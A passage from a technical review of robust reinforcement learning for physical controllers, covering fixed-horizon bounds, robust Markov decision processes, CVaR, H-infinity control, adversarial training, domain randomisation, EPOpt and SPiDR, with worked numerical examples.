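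Their proof relies on the fact that a model estimated from recorded transitions never contains an impossible one. A dynamics shift, however, may introduce a failure that the nominal system cannot have. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, had already shown that the best success probability is continuous in the transition probabilities as long as the set of possible transitions stays the same. Even then, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can have a large effect. A machine that finishes its task with probability one in a million at each step, and breaks with the same probability, succeeds half the time. If the chance of breaking rises to three in a million, it succeeds only a quarter of the time.

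Two further results set no bound on how long learning takes. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) resolves a question left open by Alur and colleagues. It constructs an algorithm whose controllers approach the best success probability in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability and halves the guess at each stage of training. With probability 1, every controller from some stage onwards is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a user can't tell when training has reached it.

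### A bound for runs of fixed length

A time limit removes the jump. Let H be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the largest L1 distance between the two systems' next-state distributions, as in the simulation lemma. Imagine running the same controller on both systems, with the random outcomes paired so that the two runs agree as often as possible. While they agree, they separate at the next step with a probability of at most ε/2. Over H steps, they separate with a probability of at most Hε/2. Runs that never separate either both succeed or both fail, so

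|success probability on system 1 − success probability on system 2| ≤ Hε/2.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) contains a lemma of this form, which adds up the mismatches step by step. For the machine with δ = 0.001, ε is 0.002, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.2 over 200 steps, and the actual loss is 0.18.

The bound also limits the loss in probability of success from choosing a controller on the wrong system. As with the simulation lemma, this loss is at most twice the bound, so the chosen controller's probability of success is within Hε of the best. The objective of succeeding within a fixed number of steps is therefore robust in Alur and colleagues' sense.

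However, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for most physical changes. To limit the loss to 10 percentage points over 200 steps, ε can be at most 0.001, but on the noise-free cart-pole even a slightly weaker motor raises ε to its maximum of 2. A time limit guarantees continuity in the transition probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller will tolerate heavier loads or longer poles.

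### Real missions are finite

No machine has to run for ever, so the infinite horizon in these theorems is a poor objective as well as a fragile one. Every real machine has some risk of failure, and if that risk never fades, every controller has the same probability of surviving for ever, which is 0.

But a finite mission can be much longer than a training run. At 0.02 seconds per step, a 200-step cart-pole run lasts 4 seconds, and an hour contains 900 stretches of that length. If a controller has a 99% chance of surviving each stretch, and failures in different stretches are independent, its chance of surviving the hour is about 0.01%. If the same few systems account for all the failures, the chance may still be close to 99%.

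The time limit can also decide which controller is best. The detour, with a 0.001 chance of success per step, overtakes the 99% short cut only if the mission allows more than about 4,600 steps. A limit that is too short also rewards controllers that leave the system in a bad state, like the drifting peg in Song and colleagues' experiment. Requiring a suitable final state, such as a nearly upright and slow-moving pole, would exclude these controllers.

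### What the objective has to include

The objective therefore needs a horizon H and a threshold for success as well as the distribution D of dynamics. The threshold matters because success probability ignores how narrowly a run succeeds. On the nominal cart-pole, a controller that lets the pole swing to 11° and one that keeps it within 1° can both succeed every time. Training then has no reason to prefer the steadier one, even if the other fails with a slightly longer pole. A limit of 5° in training would separate them. (R2L has a threshold on the return, but it would need a distribution of dynamics as well.)

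In the example of the robot on the slope, the distribution changes the decision. Suppose that half of all robots slip with probability 0.001 per step and the rest never slip. Over 200 steps, holding is 91% reliable and stepping down is 99% reliable. Over 10 steps, holding is slightly better, at 99.5%. A designer who considers only robots that never slip will choose holding at every horizon.

Averaging over D also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the assumed parameters. If D assigns 5% of its probability to the wrong systems, the calculated reliability of any fixed controller is wrong by at most 5 percentage points, whatever the horizon. For example, suppose pole lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and their true mean is 1 centimetre above the assumed one. Each controller's reliability then differs from the calculated value by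 at most 4 percentage points, even if the controller's success probability drops from 1 to 0 at some length. With a single nominal length instead of a distribution, a 1-centimetre error could turn certain success into certain failure.

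## What does designing for the worst case achieve, and what does it cost?

Designers often know which versions of a system are possible but not how likely each one is. Worst-case design requires only the list of possible versions. It means choosing the controller whose lowest expected reward across those versions is as high as possible.

### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table P of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set U of such tables. The designer solves

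max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ],

where J is the expected discounted return. The minimum works like an opponent who sees the controller and then picks the system on which it earns least. U might contain every table close to an estimate from data, with more room where data are scarce. If U has a 95% chance of containing the true table, the controller's true expected return has at least a 95% chance of reaching the worst-case value, as Grand-Clément notes. It can fall short only if the true table lies outside U.

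The best controller may need memory, even if U contains only two systems. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. On one system only the first action leads to a reward, and on the other only the second does. Without memory, the controller can do no better than choose at random, which earns 2.4 with γ = 0.9. A controller that chooses at random once, observes the result and then always takes the right action earns 4.3 on either system.

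The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even finding the worst case for a fixed controller is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a road map with n towns as the states. The opponent chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities must add up to 1 both for the roads out of each town and for the roads into it. The traveller earns 1 for every step spent in the home town, so the opponent tries to delay each visit there. The discounted return can't be lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that minimum only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard.

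### Rectangular sets and robust value iteration

In the road map, the opponent's choice in one town limits the choices in the others. The problem becomes much easier if the opponent can choose the worst dynamics in each state independently. A set of possible dynamics that allows this is called rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three unknown probabilities: x and y for two actions in one state, and z for an action in another.

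- If each can take any value between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is rectangular in states and actions.
- If y must equal 2x, the set is rectangular only in states.
- If z must also equal x, the set is not rectangular.

For sets that are rectangular in states and actions, robust value iteration starts with any estimate v(s) of the value of each state and repeats the update

v(s) ← max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ].

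Ordinary value iteration uses the same update without the minimum. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge.

A single update, or backup, shows how taking the minimum changes a decision. Suppose action 1 leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one worth 0, while action 2 always leads to a state worth 85. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, action 1 is worth 90, so an ordinary controller chooses it. If the failure probability may rise by 0.1, action 1 is worth only 80 in the worst case, so the robust controller chooses action 2. This choice gains 5 points if the failure probability rises by 0.1 and loses 5 points if it doesn't rise. The two actions are worth the same if it rises by 0.05.

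When the set is rectangular only in states, the controller may do better by choosing actions at random. Suppose two actions are each worth 90, and the opponent can add a total of 0.1 to their failure probabilities. If the controller always takes the same action, the opponent adds all 0.1 to that action's failure probability, and the value falls to 80. If the controller chooses by coin toss, the opponent has to allocate the 0.1 before the toss, and the value falls only to 85.

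Robust updates also take longer to compute. Petrik (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, timed them on an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. An ordinary update took 0.04 seconds. With a general-purpose solver, a robust update took 1.1 minutes for a set that was rectangular in states and actions, and 16.7 minutes for one that was rectangular only in states. Specialised algorithms reduced these times to 0.6 and 0.7 seconds.

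### The worst expected return is still an average

Worst-case design takes the minimum over the dynamics, but J is still an average over the noise, so the worst expected return does not measure the probability of success. Suppose the failure probability of action 1 can rise by only 0.02. Its worst expected value is then 88, so the robust controller chooses it over the certain 85 from action 2, although action 1 fails in up to 12% of runs and action 2 never fails.

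With the undiscounted success-or-failure reward described earlier, the minimum is the lowest success probability on any system in U. If 100 and 85 both count as success, action 1 scores 0.88 and action 2 scores 1.

### How much reward does robustness cost?

In Petrik's simulated farm, the state is the size of a pest population, and the controller chooses between no pesticide and four pesticides of increasing strength. The best controller for the nominal system earned $8,820. Petrik then let the opponent change the transition probabilities in each state by a total L1 distance of 0.05, shared between the actions, which moves at most 2.5% of the probability. In the worst case, the same controller lost $7,961.

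A controller designed for an uncertainty set that was rectangular in states and actions earned $7,125 on the nominal system and lost $27 in the worst case. A controller that was designed for the shared budget and could randomize its actions earned $7,306 on the nominal system and $3,942 in the worst case. Compared with the controller designed for the nominal system alone, it earned 17% less on that system but almost $12,000 more in the worst case.

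Enlarging the set can lose more than it gains. In another comparison with slightly different figures, Petrik designed controllers for three sizes of set and evaluated each controller at all three sizes.

| Size assumed in design | Return at size 0 | Return at size 0.05 | Return at size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,850 | −$6,725 | −$60,171 |
| 0.05 | $7,408 | −$25 | −$46,256 |
| 0.4 | −$622 | −$2,485 | −$31,613 |

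The controller designed for the largest set loses money even when nothing has changed. It does better than the other two only under very large changes, when all three lose a lot. With worst-case design, the designer therefore still has to judge what is likely in order to decide how large the set should be.

### A load that is heavy in one state and light in the next

Rectangularity makes the calculation possible, but it also adds systems that can't exist. Suppose a delivery robot carries a load of unknown weight up a ramp and then across a windy bridge. With a heavy load it fails on the ramp 20% of the time, and with a light load it fails on the bridge 20% of the time. Nothing else goes wrong. The weight doesn't change during the trip, so the robot has at least an 80% chance of success.

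A rectangular set allows the load to be heavy on the ramp and light on the bridge, so the calculated worst-case reliability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If a detour succeeds 70% of the time whatever the load, it looks better by this calculation, but choosing it lowers the real worst-case reliability from 80% to 70%.

The same problem arises for any physical parameter that stays constant during a run, because a single mass or length fixes the dynamics in every state at once. Grand-Clément proves that, for a controller without memory, an opponent who picks new dynamics at every step after seeing the state produces the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set containing U. Designing for a rectangular set therefore protects against a load that changes from step to step, which is reasonable for a sloshing tank but too pessimistic for a sealed crate.

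One way to reduce the pessimism is to limit how often the dynamics can differ from the nominal ones during a run. Grand-Clément describes this model under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". If the limit is k, the state also records how many departures have occurred, which makes the list of states k + 1 times as long but lets value iteration work again. If the nominal load is medium and k = 1, the robot's worst case is 80%, the correct figure. But on a long ramp, a heavy load would count as a departure at every step, so the model suits rare jolts better than lasting changes.

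Another model builds all the transition probabilities by mixing a few unknown distributions in known proportions, which ties uncertainty in one state to uncertainty in others. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that only rectangular sets allow value iteration on the original states for every choice of rewards. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the mixture model also allows value iteration, but its worst case is then the same as that of a larger, rectangular set, so tying the states together gains less than it seems to.

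Scenario design also avoids rectangularity, because each sampled load stays the same in every state.

### Best-effort controllers

Controllers with the same worst-case reward can earn very different rewards under other dynamics. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ per attempt and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action reaches the rewarding state and every controller counts as optimal. For every other value of ξ, the second action is better. With ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it earns 4.5 and the first earns 2.9.

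Abate and colleagues therefore require that the controller have the best possible worst case and that no other controller do at least as well on every system in the set and better on at least one. They prove that such a controller always exists for the state-rectangular sets they study, and compute it with little more work than robust value iteration. Their motivating example is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's controller, so there is no reason to plan only for an opponent.

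This requirement only decides between actions whose worst cases are equal. In the earlier backup, action 2 has the better worst case, 85 against 80, so a best-effort controller still chooses it and gives up 5 points if the dynamics don't change.

### CVaR as a worst case

The average over the worst fraction of runs, CVaR, turns out to be a worst case too. Let w be a weight for each possible run, so that a run with w = 2 becomes twice as likely. Then

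CVaR_α(G) = min over w of E[wG], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

To see why, take any permitted w and any number b. Since E[w] = 1,

E[wG] = b + E[w(G − b)] ≥ b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α.

The inequality holds because the weighted shortfall below b is largest when w equals its maximum, 1/α. Maximizing the right side over b gives the earlier formula for CVaR, so no permitted weights can make the average lower than CVaR. The average equals CVaR when w is 1/α on the worst fraction α of runs and 0 on the rest.

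Controller A from the earlier comparison returns 20 in 10% of runs and 200 in the others. For α = 0.2, the weights can be at most 5, so the bad runs can make up at most half of the total weight. Giving them that much weight produces an average of 110, which is A's 20% CVaR.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, express these weights as changes in the dynamics. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. An opponent can multiply each transition probability by a factor, as long as the product of the factors along any run is at most 1/α. CVaR equals the lowest expected return the opponent can cause within that limit. Because the limit applies to the whole run, the opponent can't choose the worst case at every step, as it can with a rectangular set.

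Suppose a robot crosses ten patches of ice and has an independent 10% chance of slipping on each, losing a point per slip. In the worst 10% of runs, it loses 2.8 points on average. If the opponent could instead multiply the probability of a slip by ten on every patch, the robot would slip on all of them and lose ten points. The original probability of such a run is one in ten billion, and an opponent with a budget of 10 for the whole run could raise it only to one in a billion.

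The weights can make a rare run common only if it already has some chance of occurring. On a noise-free cart-pole with a fixed starting state and a deterministic controller, every run is the same, so CVaR equals the ordinary return and gives no protection against a weaker motor. To provide that protection, the training runs have to include other motors. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) covers this case and shows that CVaR over both the unknown system and the noise equals a worst case in which the opponent reweights the distribution of systems as well as the transitions.

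CVaR over random systems therefore protects against errors in the distribution D. Suppose training draws pole lengths uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The 20% CVaR is then a lower bound on the average return for any distribution in which no length is more than five times as common as in training, such as a uniform distribution between 1.3 and 1.5 metres.

The same argument applies to reliability. If the controller fails in 2% of runs under D, and no system is more than five times as common in use as under D, it fails in at most 10% of runs in use. When each run either succeeds or fails, a higher success probability never lowers CVaR, so a designer who maximises reliability under D also gets the best guarantee of this kind.

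### H-infinity control

H-infinity control, a form of worst-case design used by control engineers, limits how much a feedback loop can amplify a disturbance of any shape. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, point out that traditional robust control focuses on stability rather than a reward function.

Take the system ẋ = x + u + w, where w is the disturbance and the cost is x² + u² added up over time. Under the controller u = −kx, the total cost is at most g² times the total of w², where g = √(1 + k²)/(k − 1). The LQR has k = 2.41 and g = 1.85. The standard H-infinity controller designed to keep g below 1.5 has k = 4.04 and g = 1.37, which gives it a lower worst-case bound, but its average cost under ordinary random noise is 18% higher than the LQR's.

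A limit on amplification also covers errors in the model. A motor that is 30% too strong has the same effect as a disturbance of 0.3u. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability as long as the relative error is below 1/g, which is 54% for the LQR and 73% for the H-infinity controller. This guarantee is pessimistic, since a motor that is too strong never destabilises either loop in this example.

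### Adversarial training

Value iteration needs a finite list of states, and Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) note in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that robust versions of it scale badly to complex tasks. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed a worst-case training method for neural networks called robust adversarial reinforcement learning. One network controls a simulated machine, and a second, the opponent, applies forces to it. The two train in turn, the controller to raise the expected reward and the opponent to lower it. Other versions let the opponent alter the controller's commands, or search for the worst dynamics parameters within a set.

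Training the controller and the opponent in turn can fail even on the one-variable system above. Suppose the opponent chooses w and receives a penalty of 2.25w², which corresponds to the limit g = 1.5. The solution to this game is the controller with k = 4.04. But if training starts from the LQR, the opponent can raise the controller's cost by up to 3.41 (1.85²) per unit of w², while its penalty rises by only 2.25. A larger disturbance can therefore always increase the opponent's net gain, so the best disturbance is infinitely strong and training diverges. To avoid this, the initial controller must already be robust enough to have g below 1.5.

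Training can also go wrong on the controller's turn. At the solution, the opponent's rule is w = 1.8x, and its charge is about 7.3x². If the controller trains against this fixed rule and stops acting, x grows without limit. The controller is charged x² and the opponent 7.3x², so the controller's score keeps improving while the system runs away. Replacing the charge with a fixed limit on the opponent's force prevents these infinite scores, but the designer then has to choose the limit. With neural networks, the opponent may also fail to find the worst disturbance, so a controller that withstands the one it found may still fail under others.

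### Adversarial diffusion models

Foffano and colleagues use the link between CVaR and worst cases to generate difficult training runs. Their opponent is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic sample remains, in this case an entire run. A model that predicts one time step after another takes its own predictions as input, so small errors accumulate. Generating the run as a whole reduces this problem.

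The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller on the training system and record the results.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate similar runs.
3. Generate new runs, but nudge each denoising step in the direction that lowers the return.
4. Train the controller on these bad runs.

Ideally, the third step would produce only runs from the worst fraction α. Those runs aren't known in advance, so the method approximates them by weighting each run in proportion to exp(−cG), where c sets the strength of the nudge. With c = 0.01, controller A's bad runs would make up 40% of the generated runs instead of 10%, the same share that the 25% CVaR allows. But the exponential weights have no sharp cutoff and are the weights for entropic risk. Foffano and colleagues therefore discuss how to tune the nudge so that the weights stay within the limits for CVaR.

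The paper reports that its controllers coped better with altered physics than those of earlier robust methods on standard simulated tasks. The theory only partly explains this result. The diffusion model learns from runs on the training system, which provide no direct evidence of how a heavier or longer pole would move. The nudges may produce similar motions, but the CVaR argument does not guarantee this.

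### Maximum-entropy learning

Some robustness may come without an opponent. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

objective = E[ Σ ( r_t + α H(a_t) ) ],

where H(a_t) is the entropy of the controller's choice at step t. (The α here is the size of the bonus, not the fraction in CVaR.) The entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action, and ln 2 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. In an experiment by Eysenbach and Levine, a simulated robot had to push a puck to a goal. Ordinary training produced a single route, and the robot almost always hit an obstacle that appeared only in testing. With the entropy bonus, the robot learned many routes, and often got round the obstacle.

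Eysenbach and Levine also prove that maximum-entropy learning maximises a lower bound on a robust objective. For runs of T steps with positive rewards and α = 1, the bound is

worst expected return over U ≥ T exp( E[ Σ ( (1/T) ln r_t + H(s_{t+1}) + H(a_t) ) ] − ε ).

H(s_{t+1}) is the entropy of the next state, given the present state and action. U contains all dynamics p̃ for which the sum over the run of

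ln Σ p(s′ | s, a)/p̃(s′ | s, a), with the inner sum over all actions a and next states s′,

is at most ε on average under the nominal dynamics p. Dynamics that make a normally likely transition very unlikely have a large sum and fall outside U. The published inequality leaves out −ε, but the bound fails without it. For a single step with one state, a reward of 1 and two equally likely actions, it would promise at least 2, while the true value is 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus.

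For the theorem to guarantee robustness for a reward r, a controller with an entropy bonus has to be trained on the logarithm of r plus the entropy of the next state, not on r itself. The designer can ignore the next-state entropy only if the noise is equally strong everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus.

The bound can be too weak to be useful for long runs. In a noise-free system with two actions, 200 steps and a reward of 1 per step, U contains the nominal system only if ε is at least 200 ln 2, or about 139. A controller that takes one action with probability 0.9 at every step has an entropy of 0.325 per step, or 65 in total. Its guaranteed return is then 200 × exp(65 − 139), which is practically zero. Only a controller that chose actions almost at random would have a substantial guarantee, and it could not balance a pole.

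## What does training on many versions of the system achieve?

Worst-case design assumes an opponent who picks the dynamics. Domain randomisation assumes chance instead. The designer chooses a distribution D of dynamics parameters φ, and the training program looks for the controller with the highest expected reward averaged over D:

max over π of E[ J(π, φ) ], with φ drawn from D.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this objective for a robot arm. At the start of each run, the program draws new values for masses, friction and other quantities, most of which stay fixed until the run ends. The learning algorithm then updates the controller on the recorded runs as usual. Only the simulator changes, so the method works with almost any learning algorithm.

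With the success-or-failure reward described earlier, this average is the controller's reliability under D.

### How the range changes the controller

Suppose a walking robot earns v points for walking at speed v, but falls and earns nothing if the floor's grip is below v/2. The robot can't measure the grip. The table shows the best speed when the grip in training is fixed or follows a uniform distribution.

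| Grip in training | Points for a fall | Best speed | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | −10 | 0.4 | 0% |

A robot trained only on a grip of 1 falls on any floor with less grip. Training on the narrow range makes it a fifth slower but prevents falls on floors with grip as low as 0.8. Training on the wide range produces a robot that runs at speed 1.8 and falls on slippery floors, because this averages about 1 point, while a speed of 0.4, which is safe on every floor, earns only 0.4.

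A penalty of 10 points per fall reverses the result, and the robot walks at 0.4 even on floors where 2 would be safe. Training on a wide range therefore makes a controller cautious only if the penalty for failure is large enough, here more than 2.8 points. On Doyle's system, the penalty for instability is unlimited, so training with random gains could not favor a controller that left some cases unstable.

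The robot is also cautious because it cannot measure the grip. If it could, it would walk at a speed of twice the grip value and average 2 points over the wide range.

Patwardhan and Wang object that randomisation doesn't guarantee that a controller works throughout the range, or equally well on all the sampled systems. The designer also has to choose the right parameters to vary. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this choice matters on five simulated tasks with a limit on unsafe behaviour. Under altered dynamics, controllers trained without randomisation stayed within the limit in 51% of cases. Randomising the parameter that changed in the tests raised the figure to 76%, but randomising a different parameter raised it only to 55%.

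### The robot experiments that made it standard

Peng and colleagues trained controllers in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, and randomized 95 of the simulation's parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the damping of each joint ranged from a fifth to twenty times its normal value. They ran the controllers on the real arm without further training. A network with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials. It did about as well after they stuck a packet of crisps under the puck to change its friction.

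The fairest test of randomisation compares two networks without memory. The one trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, and the one trained without it failed in all 10. If randomisation had made no difference, the chance of all eight successes falling in the randomised group would have been only about 0.15%.

Varying some parameters in training mattered more than varying others. Success fell to 5 of 17 trials when the time between commands was held constant in training, but only to 14 of 22 when the masses of the arm's parts were held constant. The parameters that matter most can differ between robots. *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) reports that randomising the geometry was more important than randomising the dynamics for a robot hand that worked by touch alone.

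In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI applied randomisation to a harder task, turning a block in a five-fingered robot hand to one requested orientation after another. They trained controllers with different kinds of randomisation left out and ran each one ten times on the real hand. In each run, they counted how many rotations in a row the hand completed, up to 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time.

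| Left out of training | Median rotations | Runs with at least 10 rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 6 of 10 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 4 of 10 |
| Physical parameters | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Delays, motor play, random forces and similar effects | 2 | 1 of 10 |
| All of these | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Even with every kind of randomisation, the hand was unreliable. Its ten runs ranged from 1 rotation to 50, while the median in simulation was 50. The controller also needed about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 without randomisation, to reach the same performance in its own simulator.

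### Do wider ranges help or hurt?

A year later, OpenAI ran the same controller on the same kind of hand, and the median number of rotations fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, suspect that changes to the hardware and the simulator caused the drop. A new controller trained with the old, manually chosen randomization ranges had a median of 1 rotation on the real hand, compared with 50 in simulation.

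Their solution, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single version of the simulator and widens the ranges as the controller improves. After the same training time, a controller trained this way had a median of 11.5 rotations on the real hand. In simulation it averaged 40.5 rotations, slightly fewer than the 42.5 of the controller trained on the hand-picked ranges, because the test used those ranges. Another controller, trained for longer, at a larger scale and with the widest ranges, reached a median of 42 on the real hand.

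Controllers trained on wider ranges thus did better on the real hand. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wider ranges, because the ranges also widened gradually during training and the best controller had more training. In a separate test in simulation, controllers trained on fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly than those whose ranges widened gradually, and the wider the fixed range, the slower they learned.

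Memory may explain why the wide ranges didn't make these controllers too cautious. In the 2018 experiments, a network with memory achieved a median of 13 rotations, compared with 3.5 for one without. After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could also tell from the network's memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The network was apparently estimating part of φ during the run and adjusting its behavior to match.

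Randomisation remains common. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "de facto tool" for moving controllers from simulation to real robots, and it is one of 17 robust methods in Chen and colleagues' October 2026 software library. It also takes much less computation than it used to. Training OpenAI's hand controller took about 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. In the *SPiDR* experiments, which used different tasks, training each controller for up to 200 million simulated steps took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

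### EPOpt: training on the worst runs

An average can hide rare failures, so some methods give the difficult systems more weight. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximise the CVaR over systems, the average return on the worst fraction of them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of dynamics parameters from D.
2. Run the controller once on each of the 240 simulated systems.
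3. Sort the runs by return and keep the worst 10%, which is 24 runs.
4. Update the controller using only those 24 runs.

Training on the worst runs from the beginning was unstable, because the controller had not yet found any good behaviour to build on. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all 240 runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

The third step differs slightly from the objective, which ranks systems by their expected return. The program runs each system only once, so it can't distinguish a difficult system from an unlucky run. This is the same distinction as the one between controllers A and A* in the earlier comparison.

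After training, EPOpt can correct D by running the controller on the system where it will be used and recording the motion. Each candidate φ then receives a weight equal to its probability under the old D times the probability that a system with this φ would have produced the recorded motion. EPOpt fits a new D to the weighted candidates and trains again. Small differences between candidates compound over a run. If one mass makes each recorded step 1% more probable than another mass does, its weight grows by a factor of about 145 relative to the other's over 500 steps.

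Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. They varied its mass, joint damping and joint inertia, as well as the friction of the ground, and tested each controller on a grid of these values. A return above about 2,500 means the robot hopped to the end of the run without falling. The last column follows from the percentiles they report.

| Runs used for the later updates | Mean return | 10th percentile | Runs above 2,500 |
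|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal system only | 1,710 | 414 | 25–50% |
| All runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 50–75% |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 75–90% |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 90–95% |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 90–95% |

Training for the average return across random systems almost doubled the mean return, but at least a quarter of the runs still fell short of 2,500. Training on the worst 10% reduced the mean by 5% but brought at least nine runs in ten above 2,500. These shares don't measure reliability under D, because the test grid contains more extreme systems than D would produce.

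Patwardhan and Wang criticise EPOpt because its performance depends on the chosen fraction. The table supports this criticism. The 10th percentile drops by about 1,000 points when the fraction rises from 10% to 20%, although part of that drop may be chance variation between training runs.

The hopping robot also coped with changes it had not trained on. A controller trained with varying friction, damping and inertia but a fixed mass handled a broad range of masses, though it was less robust than one trained with varying masses.

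When Rajeswaran and colleagues started from a badly wrong distribution D over the system's parameters, five runs on the target system were enough to find a controller that did not fall. Learning from scratch on that system would have needed more than 20,000 runs to match the performance EPOpt reached in 11. But the target was also a simulator, and it differed from the initial guess only in the two parameters that EPOpt was estimating. The method also becomes slow when many parameters are unknown, and it has trouble if D gives the true values almost no probability.

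### SPiDR: a penalty where the simulators disagree

Some tasks have a safety limit as well as a reward. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe states, such as a collision, and requires the expected total cost to stay below that limit. With ordinary domain randomisation, the program checks the average cost over the simulated systems, which can be lower than the cost on the real system.

An example from As and colleagues, with numbers added here for illustration, has two actions that can lead to a rewarding state. The probability of reaching that state must not exceed 60%. In every simulator, the first action reaches it with probability 60% and the second with probability 50%. On the real system, the probabilities are 70% and 60%. Training chooses the first action, which then breaks the limit on the real system. The failure comes from an error that all the simulators share. Averaging doesn't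 cause it, because the simulators are identical, and no weighting of them would reveal the error.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever randomised simulators disagree:

new cost(s, a) = cost(s, a) + λ v(s, a).

To compute v, the program gives the same state and action to several simulators with different φ, then adds up the variance of each state variable across the predicted next states. The designer chooses λ. The reward remains an ordinary average.

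For example, the effect of a push differs by 0.14 radians per second between two cart-pole simulators with poles of 1 and 2 metres, which gives a variance of 0.0049. A push half as strong would halve the difference and reduce the variance to a quarter. The penalty therefore favours gentle commands whenever their effect is uncertain.

The justification is a theorem, similar to the simulation lemma, that the real expected cost exceeds the simulated average by at most a constant times the average distance between simulated and real next states. If the penalty is at least as large as this bound in every state, a controller that stays within the cost limit in simulation also does so on the real system.

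Nobody can measure that distance without real data, so SPiDR uses the variance as a substitute. As and colleagues prove that the distance is at most a constant times the variance plus further terms, one of which covers the mismatch between reality and the simulators as a group. If every simulator leaves out the friction of the track, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. In the published tests, SPiDR still kept a physical model race car and a four-legged robot within their safety limits, while ordinary randomisation exceeded them.

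### Three objectives on three floors

Suppose a robot may have to walk on a normal, dusty or wet floor, and the designer has three controllers to choose from. The fast one falls on the wet floor, which has a safety cost of 1, and the others never fall. The simulators' total disagreement over a run is 0.4 for the fast controller, 0.3 for the moderate one and 0.1 for the gentle one. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

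| Controller | Normal floor (70%) | Dusty floor (20%) | Wet floor (10%) | Average return | Average of worst 20% | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 180 | 20 | 178 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Moderate | 170 | 165 | 150 | 167 | 157.5 | 0.15 |
| Gentle | 150 | 150 | 145 | 149.5 | 147.5 | 0.05 |

Averaging selects the fast controller, although it falls in 10% of runs and the other two never fall. Adding a safety limit of 0.1 doesn't change this, because the fast controller's average cost is exactly 0.1. Training on the worst 20% selects the moderate controller. SPiDR's objective selects the gentle controller, because it is the only one that stays within the limit with the penalty included.

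If the real floor is one of these three, the moderate controller is just as safe as the gentle one, so the penalty loses 17.5 points without improving safety. The gentle controller could still be the best choice on a fourth kind of floor that none of the simulators contains. The choice also depends on λ. With λ = 0.3, the moderate controller's cost falls to 0.09, and SPiDR's objective selects that controller instead.

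If wet floors are three times as common in use as in D, and normal floors make up only half of the total, the fast controller's average drops to 142, and it now falls in 30% of runs. The moderate controller still averages 163, so training on the worst 20% has protected the designer against this error in D.

If the simulator had contained no wet floors, the fast controller would have had both the best average and the best result on the worst 20%, at 180 against 165. The safety cost would no longer have included its fall, only the disagreement between normal and dusty floors. Including the right systems in D can therefore matter more than the choice of objective.

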